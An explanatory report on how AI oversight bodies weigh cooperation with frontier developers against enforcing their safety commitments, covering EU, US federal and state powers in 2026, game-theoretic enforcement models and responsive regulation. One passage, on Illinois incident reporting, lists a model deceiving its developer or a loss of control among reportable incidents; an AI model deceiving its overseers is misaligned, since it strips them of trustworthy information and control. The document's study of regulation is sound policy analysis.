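# How regulators balance cooperation with AI developers against enforcing safety commitments

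## What AI oversight bodies inspect and what they can enforce

AI oversight means checking whether frontier developers keep the risks of their systems within limits that they have promised to respect or that the law sets. Frontier developers are the handful of firms that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An oversight body is any organisation that examines such a firm on the public's behalf. Some are regulators that can impose fines, while others are government laboratories or private evaluators that see only what a developer agrees to show them. All of them depend on the developer for most of what they learn, because it holds the models, the logs and the staff who understand both. Some must also act against the developer when it breaks a safety commitment, meaning a stated duty to limit risk. Learning from a developer and acting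 against it interfere with each other, a problem that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and aircraft makers faced long before AI.

In a hypothetical case, a developer has publicly promised to test whether each new model can help an amateur break into a power company's network before releasing it. An oversight body has placed an evaluator in the developer's offices, with a staff badge and access to the test records. Five days before a release, she finds no results from that test. An engineer openly explains that the computers were busy and an earlier model had passed, so the team decided to run the test after launch.

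If an oversight body punishes a developer as soon as an engineer tells an evaluator about a skipped safety test, it enforces one commitment but makes the next skipped test harder to find. The engineer talked because it seemed safe, and his colleagues will notice what happened. The next time the evaluator asks a question, a lawyer may answer. If the evaluator's access depends on the developer's consent, the developer can end it or delay it until the model is already on sale. Other developers that were considering letting evaluators in may also decide against it.

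If an oversight body never punishes developers, their engineers will keep talking to its evaluators, and the evaluators will keep their access. But when one developer skips a test without penalty, a rival that delayed its release by a week to run the same test learns that it could have skipped it too. Managers can then treat evaluators' demands for pre-release testing as suggestions, so the body changes very little in the industry despite knowing a lot about it.

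Most regulators would insist on the test before launch and penalize the team only if it refused. That requires the power to impose a penalty, which several AI oversight bodies do not have. It also requires some clarity about what the developer promised and to whom.

### Inspection, audit, evaluation and supervision

People use these words loosely, but the four activities would turn up different things in the case above.

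In an inspection, inspectors examine a firm's premises, systems and records directly, question staff, and choose for themselves what to look at. The evaluator who opened the test records was inspecting, and she could find the gap because she could look for something nobody had offered to show her.

An audit compares a firm's conduct over a period with a written standard and ends in a signed report. For example, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent third-party auditor every year from 2028. The auditor reports whether the firm has substantially complied with the Act's requirements, explains any material deviation, assesses the firm's internal controls and describes the methods used. An auditor would probably report the skipped test too, but perhaps months after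 the release.

A model evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves, and whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them. It could show whether the model in the case really helps amateurs attack a power company, but not that the developer had skipped its own test. Even a complete set of records, however, is no protection against an ability that nobody thought to test for. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives as a main reason for regulating frontier AI that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and escape notice.

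Supervision is continuing oversight by officials who have wide rights to information and discretion over how to respond. A supervisor might have noticed weeks earlier that the test was being postponed and dealt with it in a phone call. Banks operate under this kind of oversight. The EU's AI Act uses the word "supervision" in the heading of its section on general-purpose models, but under *Article 92* the European Commission evaluates models through separate decisions and requests for access, which is quite different from having an official there every week.

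### Who can enforce a promise

A safety commitment can take the form of a public pledge, a company framework, a code of practice or a statute. If a developer skips a test it committed to run, an oversight body's options depend heavily on which of these contains the commitment.

Nobody can directly enforce a public pledge. American developers made voluntary safety commitments after congressional hearings and a White House meeting in 2023, and in September 2026 President Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a new voluntary pact. His administration has not said how it will monitor that pact, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). A firm that breaks a pledge risks damaging its reputation, and a consumer-protection agency could perhaps claim that it deceived the public.

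A safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes the dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Unless a statute provides otherwise, only the developer's managers and board enforce it. Under an Illinois act, large developers must have a framework from 2028 and can face a civil penalty if they don't comply with it. The developer therefore writes the standard against which the state will judge it. The Act lists ten subjects that the framework must address but leaves the thresholds and tests to the developer. The developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. A developer that finds a promised test inconvenient may therefore do better to delete the promise than to break it, and a vague framework carries less risk of a penalty than a precise one.

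A code of practice spells out how firms can meet a legal duty. Signing is voluntary, but the duty applies whether or not a firm signs. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations have signed one such code, on labelling AI-generated content. Signing gives them a documented way to show compliance. The regulator enforces the law behind the code, so a firm that ignores the code must show some other way that it complies.

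A statute binds a developer whether or not it agrees, and usually names who may enforce it. In California, New York and Illinois, only the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties under the frontier AI laws, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The New York and Illinois laws also expressly bar private lawsuits. California's law has no express bar, and it lets certain employees sue over retaliation. So if a developer skips a test and the attorney general decides not to pursue it, there is mostly no one else who can.

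How a duty is worded also affects how easily it can be enforced. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts specific rules, such as a requirement to evaluate models under a set protocol, with principles, such as a requirement that systems be safe and secure. A developer that skips a required test plainly breaches the rule, but under the principle it can argue that an earlier model's result was good enough. The paper still recommends starting mostly with principles and moving towards rules as regulators learn, because safety practices are immature and detailed rules would soon be out of date. It accepts that principles cost more to enforce. An oversight body therefore most needs candid explanations from developers in the early years of such a regime.

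### Deterrence, cooperation and capture

Deterrence means getting firms to comply by making the expected penalty for a violation larger than the gain. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If skipping a test saves a developer $10 million and the chance of paying is one in four, the penalty has to exceed $40 million. This approach assumes that firms weigh penalties against gains, and regulators who use it focus on detecting and proving violations.

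Cooperative enforcement means securing compliance through advice, negotiation and time to correct faults, while holding back penalties. It suits conditions where most breaches come from confusion, haste or honest disagreement about what a duty requires. An official using this approach would count a case as a success if the developer ran a required safety test before launch, even if it paid no penalty.

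Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the interests of the firms it oversees instead of the public's. It can happen without bribery, since officials may hope for jobs in the industry or depend so much on its experts that they come to share the industry's view of what counts as a problem. Capture can look the same as successful cooperation, with friendly relations and no fines. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the firm corrected its faults, and outsiders often lack that information.

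### Powers as they stood in December 2026

The table covers the main public bodies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

| Body | Right of access | Power to punish |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office (European Commission) | Can demand documents and access to models, including weights and source code | Commission can fine up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can block a release in urgent cases |
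| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | By agreement with the developer | None |
| CAISI (now CAISSI) | By agreement with the developer | None |
| California authorities | Published documents and incident reports | Civil penalties, which the attorney general must seek in court |
| New York authorities (law takes effect 1 January 2027) | Published documents; incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |
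| Illinois authorities (most duties start in 2027 or 2028) | Incident reports within 72 hours; summaries of internal-use risk; redacted audit reports from 2028 | Up to $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against model providers, has by far the strongest position. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the office to request every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and to make the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators were doing. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. Of the powers in the table, this is the clearest one for stopping the release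 in the invented case, though a single skipped test might not meet the conditions. The AI Act also allows a more cooperative approach. Under Article 92, the AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" about internal testing and safeguards before it requests access to a model. Any request for access must state the fines for refusal.

CAISI cannot make a comparable threat. It sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluation before release. A presidential order of June 2026 added a voluntary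 scheme for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Participating developers give the government up to 30 days' access before the first release to trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Thirty days could be enough to discover a missing test, but developers that stay out of the scheme have no obligations under it.

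CAISI's independence is also in some doubt. The Associated Press reported in November that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two anonymous former officials said that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this could lead CAISI to soften or mute its findings in deference to the industry, while others think it could bring the centre more money and attention. These fears are not evidence of regulatory capture. CAISI may not have stopped publishing entirely, since NIST lists an entry on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from August 2026. An evaluator would not need the developer's consent to test that model, because its weights are public.

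The states can impose penalties but can inspect less. The Illinois Act does not let officials test a model themselves. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours, a duty that the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says matches New York's. These incidents are essentially death or injury from stolen weights or a loss of control, other catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A skipped test does not qualify, so Illinois would learn of it from an employee using the Act's whistleblower protections or from the annual audit, though the developer may redact trade secrets and security details from the copy it sends. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audit has no counterpart in California or New York.

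The fines are small, too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois copied New York's amounts. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer in Illinois, with revenue of just over $500 million, the maximum fine for a first violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The European maximum is at least fifteen times that share.

California's was the only one of the three state laws in force in December 2026. Most of the Illinois Act starts on 1 January 2027, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the later date for audits leaves time to build the expertise they require. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported in late November that federal efforts to override state AI laws had so far come from executive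 action rather than a statute. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described the main House bill as still under revision.

### Why AI developers are hard to inspect

An AI oversight body has perhaps half a dozen firms to inspect, whereas a restaurant inspector sees hundreds of kitchens, learns what is normal, and can risk annoying any one owner. The AI body can't easily tell whether skipping one test a year is unusually careless or about average. If one developer stops cooperating, the body loses its view of a large part of the field, and the developer knows this when it negotiates. The small number of firms also makes confidentiality harder to protect. Illinois plans to publish anonymised information about incidents from 2029, but an informed reader may often guess which firm was involved.

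The technology also changes faster than the oversight. A developer may release several models between annual audits, and a test protocol written into law can be obsolete before anyone enforces it. Schuett and colleagues argue for principles partly for this reason. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information, so the officials who must interpret those principles initially know less than the developers they are judging.

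Regulators also have no agreed measure of AI safety comparable to a car crash test. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own) act in the real world. In his example of an agent that books a flight, older methods would check whether the final booking was correct and could miss a serious mistake along the way. This makes it harder to justify either trusting developers or punishing them. A developer could pass every promised test and still release a dangerous model. If it skips a test, it has clearly broken its commitment, but nobody may be able to say how much danger that added.

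Finally, the developer produces most of the evidence. It runs the tests, keeps the logs, writes the framework and decides, at least at first, whether an event was an incident. Outside checks help to a limited extent. The Illinois General Assembly barred payments that depend on an audit's result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. Private evaluators who work by invitation provide a weaker check, because the developer can limit their access or do without them. The European rules do the most to provide evidence that the developer has not shaped, because the Commission can appoint its own experts and must consider their recent contracts with the provider when it judges their independence. The evaluator in the invented case had no such independent evidence, and found the missing test because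 the developer's records accurately showed a gap. If someone had filed the earlier model's results under the new model's name, she would have had to rerun the test herself to find out.

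## What game theory says about cooperation and punishment

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In its models of enforcement, a firm decides whether to obey a rule, and a regulator decides how closely to monitor the firm and how harshly to respond to violations. Each chooses what is best for itself, given what it expects the other to do. Most of these models come from work on crime and pollution. They show how much patience, detection or punishment it takes to keep a self-interested firm compliant, and some of these amounts are surprisingly large. The models can't predict what a particular AI developer will do.

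### The fine and the chance of paying it

Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, asked how much the public should spend on catching offenders and how severely it should punish them. His approach rests on the deterrence condition, which requires the expected penalty to exceed the gain from the offense.

Suppose a hypothetical developer has an annual turnover of $20 billion. The law requires a safety test that would delay its next release by a month and cost it $200 million in lost sales. The maximum fine for skipping the test is 3% of turnover, or $600 million. If the regulator has only a 20% chance of discovering the violation, the expected penalty is $120 million, so skipping the test leaves the developer $80 million better off on average. To make testing the better financial choice, the regulator would have to catch more than one violation in three, or the legislature would have to raise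 the fine above $1 billion.

Raising the fine is cheaper than raising the chance of detection, since inspectors draw salaries and a threat costs little until it is carried out. Once the fine reaches its legal cap, only better detection can increase deterrence further. Becker treated detection as something the public buys by spending on police and courts, but an AI oversight body gets much of it from the developer's own staff. If a harsh penalty makes engineers stop sharing information and the chance of detection falls from 20% to 10%, the expected penalty for the next violation halves to $60 million, even though the statutory fine hasn't changed.

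### How repeated dealings make cooperation pay

Becker's condition covers a single decision. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, studied repeated dealings between a firm and a regulator. He drew on two pollution cases in California. In one district, a firm and the local agency agreed on production changes that cut emissions by more than the legally required equipment would have, at a much lower cost. In another, a firm fought a similar rule in court, delayed its own modernisation for years, and finally installed the smallest device the law allowed. Both sides did better in the first district, but each had taken a risk. The firm could have exaggerated its reductions, and the agency could have accepted them and then demanded the equipment anyway.

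Scholz modeled this as a game in which the firm complies or evades and the regulator is flexible or strict. The table shows the firm's payoffs, using standard illustrative numbers.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 3 | 0 |
| Firm evades | 5 | 1 |

If the firm and the regulator meet only once, the firm should evade, because evading gets it 5 instead of 3 if the regulator is not strict, and 1 instead of 0 if it is. The regulator's own payoffs follow the same pattern, so it should be strict whatever the firm does. They end up in the bottom right corner, where the firm gets 1, though both would prefer the top left. This situation is called the prisoner's dilemma.

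Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile if the firm cares enough about later rounds. The firm's discount factor, which Scholz calls w, is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. It combines the firm's preference for money now over money later with its estimate of the chance that there will be a next round. A firm that values next-round payoffs a tenth less than immediate ones, and is sure of meeting the regulator again, has a w of 0.9.

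Suppose the regulator plays tit-for-tat, starting out flexible and then copying the firm's last move. A firm that evades once and then returns to compliance gets 5 in the first round and 0 in the second, when the regulator is strict. From the third round on, the regulator is flexible again. A firm that complies throughout gets 3 + 3w over the first two rounds, so compliance is better when 3 + 3w is greater than 5, which requires w to exceed 2/3.

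A harsher regulator could stay strict forever after a single evasion. The firm then has no reason to comply again, so it gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Compared with steady compliance, it gains 2 now and loses 2 in each later round, a loss worth 2w/(1 − w) today. The loss outweighs the gain when w is above 1/2. Permanent retaliation therefore deters some impatient firms that tit-for-tat would not.

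Scholz nevertheless preferred tit-for-tat, because minor violations are common, perhaps inevitable, and a firm on a permanent blacklist has nothing to gain by improving. He put the cost of capital for an average industrial company at about 20%, which gives a w of roughly 0.8 if rounds last a year, above both thresholds. The enforcement pyramid, which ranks a regulator's responses from persuasion up to severe sanctions, is based on much the same reasoning.

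### When the regulator misses most violations

The analysis so far assumes that the regulator sees every evasion. If it instead sees each one with probability p, and never finds out later about those it missed, a firm facing permanent retaliation still gains 2 by evading but suffers the later losses only with probability p. The firm complies when 2pw/(1 − w) > 2, which simplifies to w > 1/(1 + p). This threshold is 1/2 with perfect detection, as before, and 0.83 when p = 0.2.

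Tit-for-tat fares much worse. A firm that goes back to complying after a violation loses 3 in the following round if it was caught, so its expected loss is 3pw against a gain of 2. The firm complies only if w exceeds 2/(3p). Since w can't be greater than 1, even the most patient firm will violate if the regulator misses more than a third of violations.

| Share of violations detected | w needed under tit-for-tat | w needed under permanent retaliation |
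|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 50% | Impossible | 0.67 |
| 20% | Impossible | 0.83 |
| 5% | Impossible | 0.95 |

One option in between is for the regulator to stay strict for eight rounds after each violation it catches. With 20% detection and a w of 0.9, this could restore compliance if each strict round lowers the firm's payoff by 2. But if a round is a year, eight rounds is a very long time for a public agency to hold a violation against a firm. A regulator that wants to forgive AI developers quickly therefore has to be good at detecting violations.

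Scholz instead treated uncertainty as a longer round. If the regulator needs two years rather than one to learn what a firm did, a discount factor (w) of 0.8 falls to 0.64, just below the tit-for-tat threshold, even though the regulator eventually learns the truth.

### A developer that expects to pull ahead

The value of w also depends on whether the firm expects the game to continue, and AI developers may differ from factories in this respect. Imagine a developer that discounts the future by a tenth per round but also sees a 30% chance that, by the next round, it will have a lead so decisive that punishment no longer matters, perhaps because its profits would dwarf any fine or because the government would depend too much on its models to impose one. Its w is 0.9 times 0.7, or 0.63. If the regulator detected every violation, the threat of permanent retaliation would still keep this developer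 compliant, but tit-for-tat would not. If the regulator detected only 20% of violations, neither strategy would work.

The lead can also increase the reward for evading. If skipping tests helps the developer gain the lead, the payoff for evading a flexible regulator might be 10 instead of 5. Permanent retaliation then deters evasion only if w is at least 0.78 under perfect detection, or about 0.95 when the regulator sees one violation in five.

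The lead doesn't have to be real, because the developer's calculation depends on what it believes. The developer might also stop cooperating before it expects to gain the lead. Scholz points out that when a firm anticipates a change that will make cooperation unrewarding, cooperating stops being its best policy at some point before the change. A regulator could see years of good conduct right up to the release that matters most. In this model, good conduct shows that cooperation has been in the developer's interest so far, which is a weak reason to relax when the stakes rise sharply.

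Firms that are losing pose a similar problem. Scholz notes that a company close to bankruptcy cares little about future rewards, and he cites his earlier work, in which firms falling behind their peers were the most likely to break the law. A regulator overseeing half a dozen AI developers might have reason to worry about both the leading developer and the one furthest behind.

### What cooperation has to be worth to the firm

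Scholz's argument relies on rewards for cooperation as well as threats. In another of his examples, the minimum w needed for cooperation starts at 0.67. If the regulator lets cooperative firms reach the same goal by cheaper methods, and this cuts their costs by 10%, the threshold drops to 0.23. Lighter sanctions for cooperative firms lower it to 0.24. The threshold depends on the difference between how the regulator treats firms that cooperate and firms that don't, so raising every penalty by the same amount doesn't change it.

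Better monitoring can even make cooperation less likely. In the same example, Scholz supposes that the regulator gets better at extracting improvements from compliant firms but no better at dealing with evasive ones. The threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.92, because freedom from close supervision was part of what compliant firms got in return for cooperating. Similarly, if an AI developer that lets evaluators work inside it faces more demands than a rival that keeps them out, cooperating has left it worse off, and other developers can see that.

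As firms start to comply, regulators are tempted to use inspectors' spare time to press those firms harder. Scholz shows that this can continue until every firm complies and each faces as much scrutiny as the evaders did at the start. A firm can't easily resist alone, because it would attract all the spare inspectors. Firms that act together can resist, and they can also bargain for a lower standard, which the agency will accept if the alternative is a worse outcome from fighting every firm. Scholz thought this most likely where a single-industry agency faces a well-organised industry, and half a dozen frontier developers could organise fairly easily.

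### Inspecting past offenders more often

*Regulatory dealing* describes a puzzle that American environmental enforcement once posed for economists. The Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violators it observed, and those it did pursue faced expected penalties that were small compared with the cost of compliance. Yet firms complied a significant part of the time, far more often than Becker's condition would suggest.

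In *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, Harrington (1988) models a regulator that sorts firms into a group it inspects lightly and a group it inspects heavily. A firm caught violating in the light group moves to the heavy one. A firm in the heavy group that passes an inspection has a chance of moving back, which gives it a reason to comply beyond avoiding the fine.

*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) illustrates the mechanism with a laboratory test. Firms in the light group face a 20% chance of inspection and a $50 fine. Firms in the heavy group face a 50% chance and a $300 fine, so their expected fine is $150 a period if they violate. Compliance costs $200, so a firm that considered only the current period would violate every time in either group.

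But passing an inspection in the heavy group gives the firm a 90% chance of returning to the light one, where violating costs it an expected $10 a period in fines. With a discount factor of 0.9, a firm that starts in the heavy group and always violates can expect to pay $1,500 in present value. If it complies in the heavy group and violates in the light one, it can expect to pay about $877. So in the heavy group it spends $200 to avoid an expected fine of $150, an effect economists call leverage.

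Firms need a realistic chance of moving back after a passed inspection. If that chance is 10% instead of 90%, the second policy costs about $1,737, more than the $1,500 for violating, and the firm gives up on compliance altogether. Cason and Gangadharan also mention a variant with a third group that no firm can leave. It can reduce violations dramatically, but if inspectors sometimes mistake a compliant firm for a violator, every firm eventually ends up in that group. Such mistakes seem likely with AI developers because there is little agreement on how to test AI models, and they are also an argument against permanent retaliation.

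The firm in this example cheats whenever it is in the light group and complies only in the heavy group, where it spends about 31% of its time over the long run. Firms with very low compliance costs always comply, and firms with very high costs never do. With leverage, small fines produce some compliance, which is useful if the aim is to reduce smoke over a year. Partial compliance is much less reassuring if it means the firm skips the tests for roughly two dangerous models out of three.

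Raymond (1999) also argued that Harrington's result may not hold unless all firms are identical and the regulator knows their compliance costs. An AI regulator would struggle to estimate those costs, such as what each developer loses from a month's delay. *Regulatory dealing* explains the puzzle differently, suggesting that an agency tolerates violations in some contexts to get more compliance in others. Repeat offenders may not be the best targets either. In a study of the Clean Water Act, Shimshack and Ward (2018) found that an extra sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at infrequent violators, because regulators seldom had to carry out the threat.

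### Lower penalties for firms that report themselves

A regulator that can't observe much of what firms do could also encourage them to report violations by reducing the penalty for those that confess. Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) explains why this doesn't have to weaken deterrence, if the regulator sets the lower penalty correctly.

In the invented case with a $600 million fine and a 20% chance of detection, a developer that skips the test and keeps quiet expects to pay $120 million. If the regulator offers a certain penalty of $119 million to any developer that reports itself, one that has already skipped the test does slightly better by reporting. A developer still deciding whether to skip faces almost the same expected cost as without the offer, so deterrence hardly changes. The regulator can then spend elsewhere the effort it would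 have used to find the firms that come forward. A second benefit, identified by Kaplow and Shavell, is that firms that report face a certain penalty instead of a gamble.

This scheme doesn't stop the developer from skipping the test, because it still stands to gain $200 million by doing so. But the regulator now finds out every time, instead of one time in five. If the regulator finds out before the release, it may be able to insist on the test, which for a dangerous model could be worth more than the fine.

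It is easy to make the discount for self-reporting too large or too small. A penalty of $20 million for self-reporters would prompt many reports, but it would also make violation worthwhile for every developer whose gain lies between $20 million and $120 million. But a developer that puts the chance of detection at 5% expects to pay only $30 million if it stays silent, so it won't report itself in return for a reduced penalty of $119 million. The regulator therefore has to keep inspecting firms that report no violations, even though frequent self-reports may make inspection look unnecessary.

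Besides the penalty, confessing may expose a firm to lawsuits or bad publicity, and under a scheme like Harrington's it could put the firm in the heavily inspected group. To keep reporting attractive, the regulator would have to reduce the penalty enough to make up for these consequences.

### Safety rules aimed at the wrong company

Often one company trains a general-purpose AI model and another adapts it for a use such as medical screening. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

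The general developer moves first and pays for some level of safety. The specialist can then pay to raise it further. A safer product earns more, and the two companies share the revenue in agreed proportions. In the simplest version, each company's cost rises with the square of the improvement it makes, so a given level of safety is cheapest when both contribute.

When all the cost and revenue parameters equal 1 and the companies split revenue evenly, the developer brings safety to 0.25 without regulation and the specialist raises it to 0.50. If the regulator requires only the specialist to reach 0.49, the developer spends nothing on safety, because it knows the specialist has to reach 0.49 to sell anything. The specialist then does all the safety work and stops at 0.49. The developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.245, the specialist's falls from about 0.19 to almost nothing, and the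 product is slightly less safe than it was with no rule.

The drop in this case is tiny, though it can be larger when the developer takes more of the revenue. Laufer and colleagues prove that in the simplest version there is always some weak floor on the specialist that backfires, as long as neither company takes all the revenue. They also find the effect in many simulated games where the companies choose how capable to make the product as well as how safe.

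Stronger floors on both companies do the opposite. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1.0, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Both would have wanted this deal without a regulator, but neither could trust the other to keep it. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some firms call for regulation. This also gives a developer a reason to cooperate with a regulator that can punish, provided the regulator will punish others too. However, the model assumes strict penalties for non-compliance and includes no inspections or undetected violations, so it can help a legislature decide whom to regulate but not how to enforce the rule.

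### Where AI developers may not fit the models

Tit-for-tat and Harrington's groups work only if the firm expects to meet the same regulator again. A developer that expects Congress to override California's safety law has little reason to care about its reputation with California's attorney general, however long it plans to stay in business. Frequent releases help. An annual w of 0.8 is equivalent to about 0.95 a quarter, so a body that examines every new model can threaten consequences much sooner than one that audits once a year.

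A more serious difficulty is that the models suit only cases where the public can recover from an evasion. Under tit-for-tat, a determined firm can evade once before the agency responds, which in Scholz's pollution example means some tons of emissions for a year. If a developer's one evasion releases a model that helps somebody disable a power grid, strict enforcement in the next round doesn't undo the harm. The thresholds for w leave out harm to the public because they depend only on the firm's gains and losses. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, explains that because fighting crime is costly, Becker's analysis implies an optimal amount of crime. Tolerating some violations makes sense for late paperwork, but the optimal amount of irreversible harm may be close to zero, and a regulator would do better to check a model before release than to rely on a penalty afterwards.

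Raising a fine also adds no deterrence once it exceeds what the firm can pay. If the chance of detection were 2%, deterring a violation worth $200 million would take a fine of more than $10 billion, half of the hypothetical developer's turnover. A company that is quickly spending its investors' money might go bankrupt before paying that much. Keeping a model off the market, as the European Commission can in urgent cases, doesn't depend on the developer's ability to pay, and it costs the developer more when the model is more valuable.

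Finally, the regulator has to want the rule enforced. In Scholz's pollution example, strict enforcement gains the agency 25 more tons of reductions than flexible enforcement, whether the firm complies or evades. If the agency values the industry's political support for flexibility more than those 25 tons, it will be flexible whatever the firm does, and the firm will evade every time. Scholz calls this the enforcement equivalent of capture.

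The same calculation can also lead an honest AI oversight body to be flexible every time, without anyone lobbying or bribing it. This happens if being strict would make it lose access to the models, and it values that access more than anything strictness could achieve. UK AISI and CAISI can't impose penalties at all. For a developer dealing only with them, the payoff is 5 for evading and 3 for complying, unless bad publicity or lost customers make up the difference.

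## Responsive regulation and its critics

Tit-for-tat gives a regulator only two moves, flexible and strict. An agency can send a letter, demand a plan, impose a fine or close a plant, and it often has to choose before it knows whether a firm is confused, careless or dishonest. Under responsive regulation, the agency starts with persuasion, gets tougher if the firm doesn't correct the fault, and relents when it does. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, built the theory on Scholz's game and on Braithwaite's fieldwork in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies.

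### Against always punishing and always persuading

When Ayres and Braithwaite wrote, most regulators believed in persuasion and most scholars of regulation believed in penalties. Braithwaite's fieldwork did not clearly support either view. Some profit-making nursing homes agreed to expensive improvements in places where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. Their managers explained that the law required it, or that the inspector was right about what residents needed. Other homes cut costs wherever they could, and the same person could behave both ways. An administrator Braithwaite watched for three days cared deeply about her residents but took offence when anybody questioned her orders. Inspectors appealed to her concern for the residents and tried not to provoke her.

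Firms that care only about money can exploit a regulator that only persuades. But always punishing leads to expensive litigation, and punitive mine inspectors can end up spending more time in court than in mines. Threats also antagonise people who would have complied anyway. Ayres and Braithwaite describe an honest taxpayer who misreads a rule. He would apologise and pay if the auditor assumed a mistake, but he fights when the auditor treats him as a cheat. Firms that resent inspectors also teach each other how to resist them and look for loopholes, which the government tries to close with ever narrower rules. Where technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, as in frontier AI, the regulator has to rely heavily on persuasion anyway.

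Friendly inspectors also learn more. In mines and nursing homes, managers would take an inspector aside, point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and show him the files. They did this partly because they thought it was right and partly because an inspector's order would make head office spend the money. An agency that never punished anyone would have been little use to them. The engineer in the invented case may be in a similar position. If he wanted to run the missing test and his managers overruled him, he has more reason to tell the evaluator when her organisation can make them reverse that decision. So the power to punish can sometimes help an oversight body get information, at least when the penalty falls on the company and not on the person who talked.

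Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, based on his experience of American price controls in the Second World War. He thought 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably obey if the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible. Such percentages are of little use with half a dozen frontier developers, since a single evader would be about 17% of the industry.

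### How the enforcement pyramid works

The pyramid in *Responsive Regulation* has six layers. An agency first tries to persuade the firm. If that fails, it escalates in turn to a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, temporary plant closure or licence suspension, and finally permanent loss of the licence. Each layer is narrower than the one below because the agency should need it less often. Ayres and Braithwaite meant the list as an example and expected different industries to need different sanctions.

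The steps also address different reasons for failing to comply. Persuasion works on firms that want to behave well, advice helps those that don't know how, and fines deter those that weigh the gains of breaking a rule against the penalty. A few firms may respond to neither persuasion nor fines, like the nursing home owners who resented taking orders so much that they let regulators close them down. Taking away the licence works even on them, because it removes their ability to do harm.

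A second pyramid applies to a whole industry. The government lets firms regulate themselves at first. If they abuse this, it moves to enforced self-regulation, where each firm writes its own rules, which a public authority must ratify and can enforce. The next level is detailed government rules with discretionary penalties, and the top level is rules with automatic penalties. The Illinois law on safety frameworks loosely resembles enforced self-regulation.

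The regulator should return to milder measures as soon as the firm reforms, as in tit-for-tat. Ayres and Braithwaite add that treating a firm as responsible encourages its managers to act responsibly. They also draw on the political theorist Robert Goodin, who advised politicians to drop a grudge once a contest is over but remember how their opponent played. A regulator could likewise open a developer's next case with a friendly question, but check the answer sooner than it would for a developer with a clean record.

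### Why persuasion needs a severe sanction in reserve

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator can rely more on persuasion when its most severe sanction is harsher. A manager who can see that refusal leads step by step to the loss of a licence has good reason to settle early. Other managers drop the idea of cheating at the thought of trouble with the authorities, without weighing the consequences, and still think of themselves as honest. This works only if the regulator leaves the threat unspoken most of the time. A boss who gives an employee $50 to buy flowers for a sick colleague shows trust, but threatening to fire him for keeping any of it would undo that.

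An earlier study of 96 Australian regulators offers some evidence for this. One group had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The Reserve Bank could take over banks, for instance, and the broadcasting regulator could shut down a station. Ayres and Braithwaite call such agencies "benign big guns". The study couldn't measure whether they achieved more than other agencies, so it shows only that great power and gentle methods often go together. That could also happen if the agencies were too close to their industries to use their powers.

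In Ayres and Braithwaite's view, the American workplace safety regulator of the 1980s constantly handed out small fines but had no severe sanction to fall back on, so it annoyed firms without frightening them.

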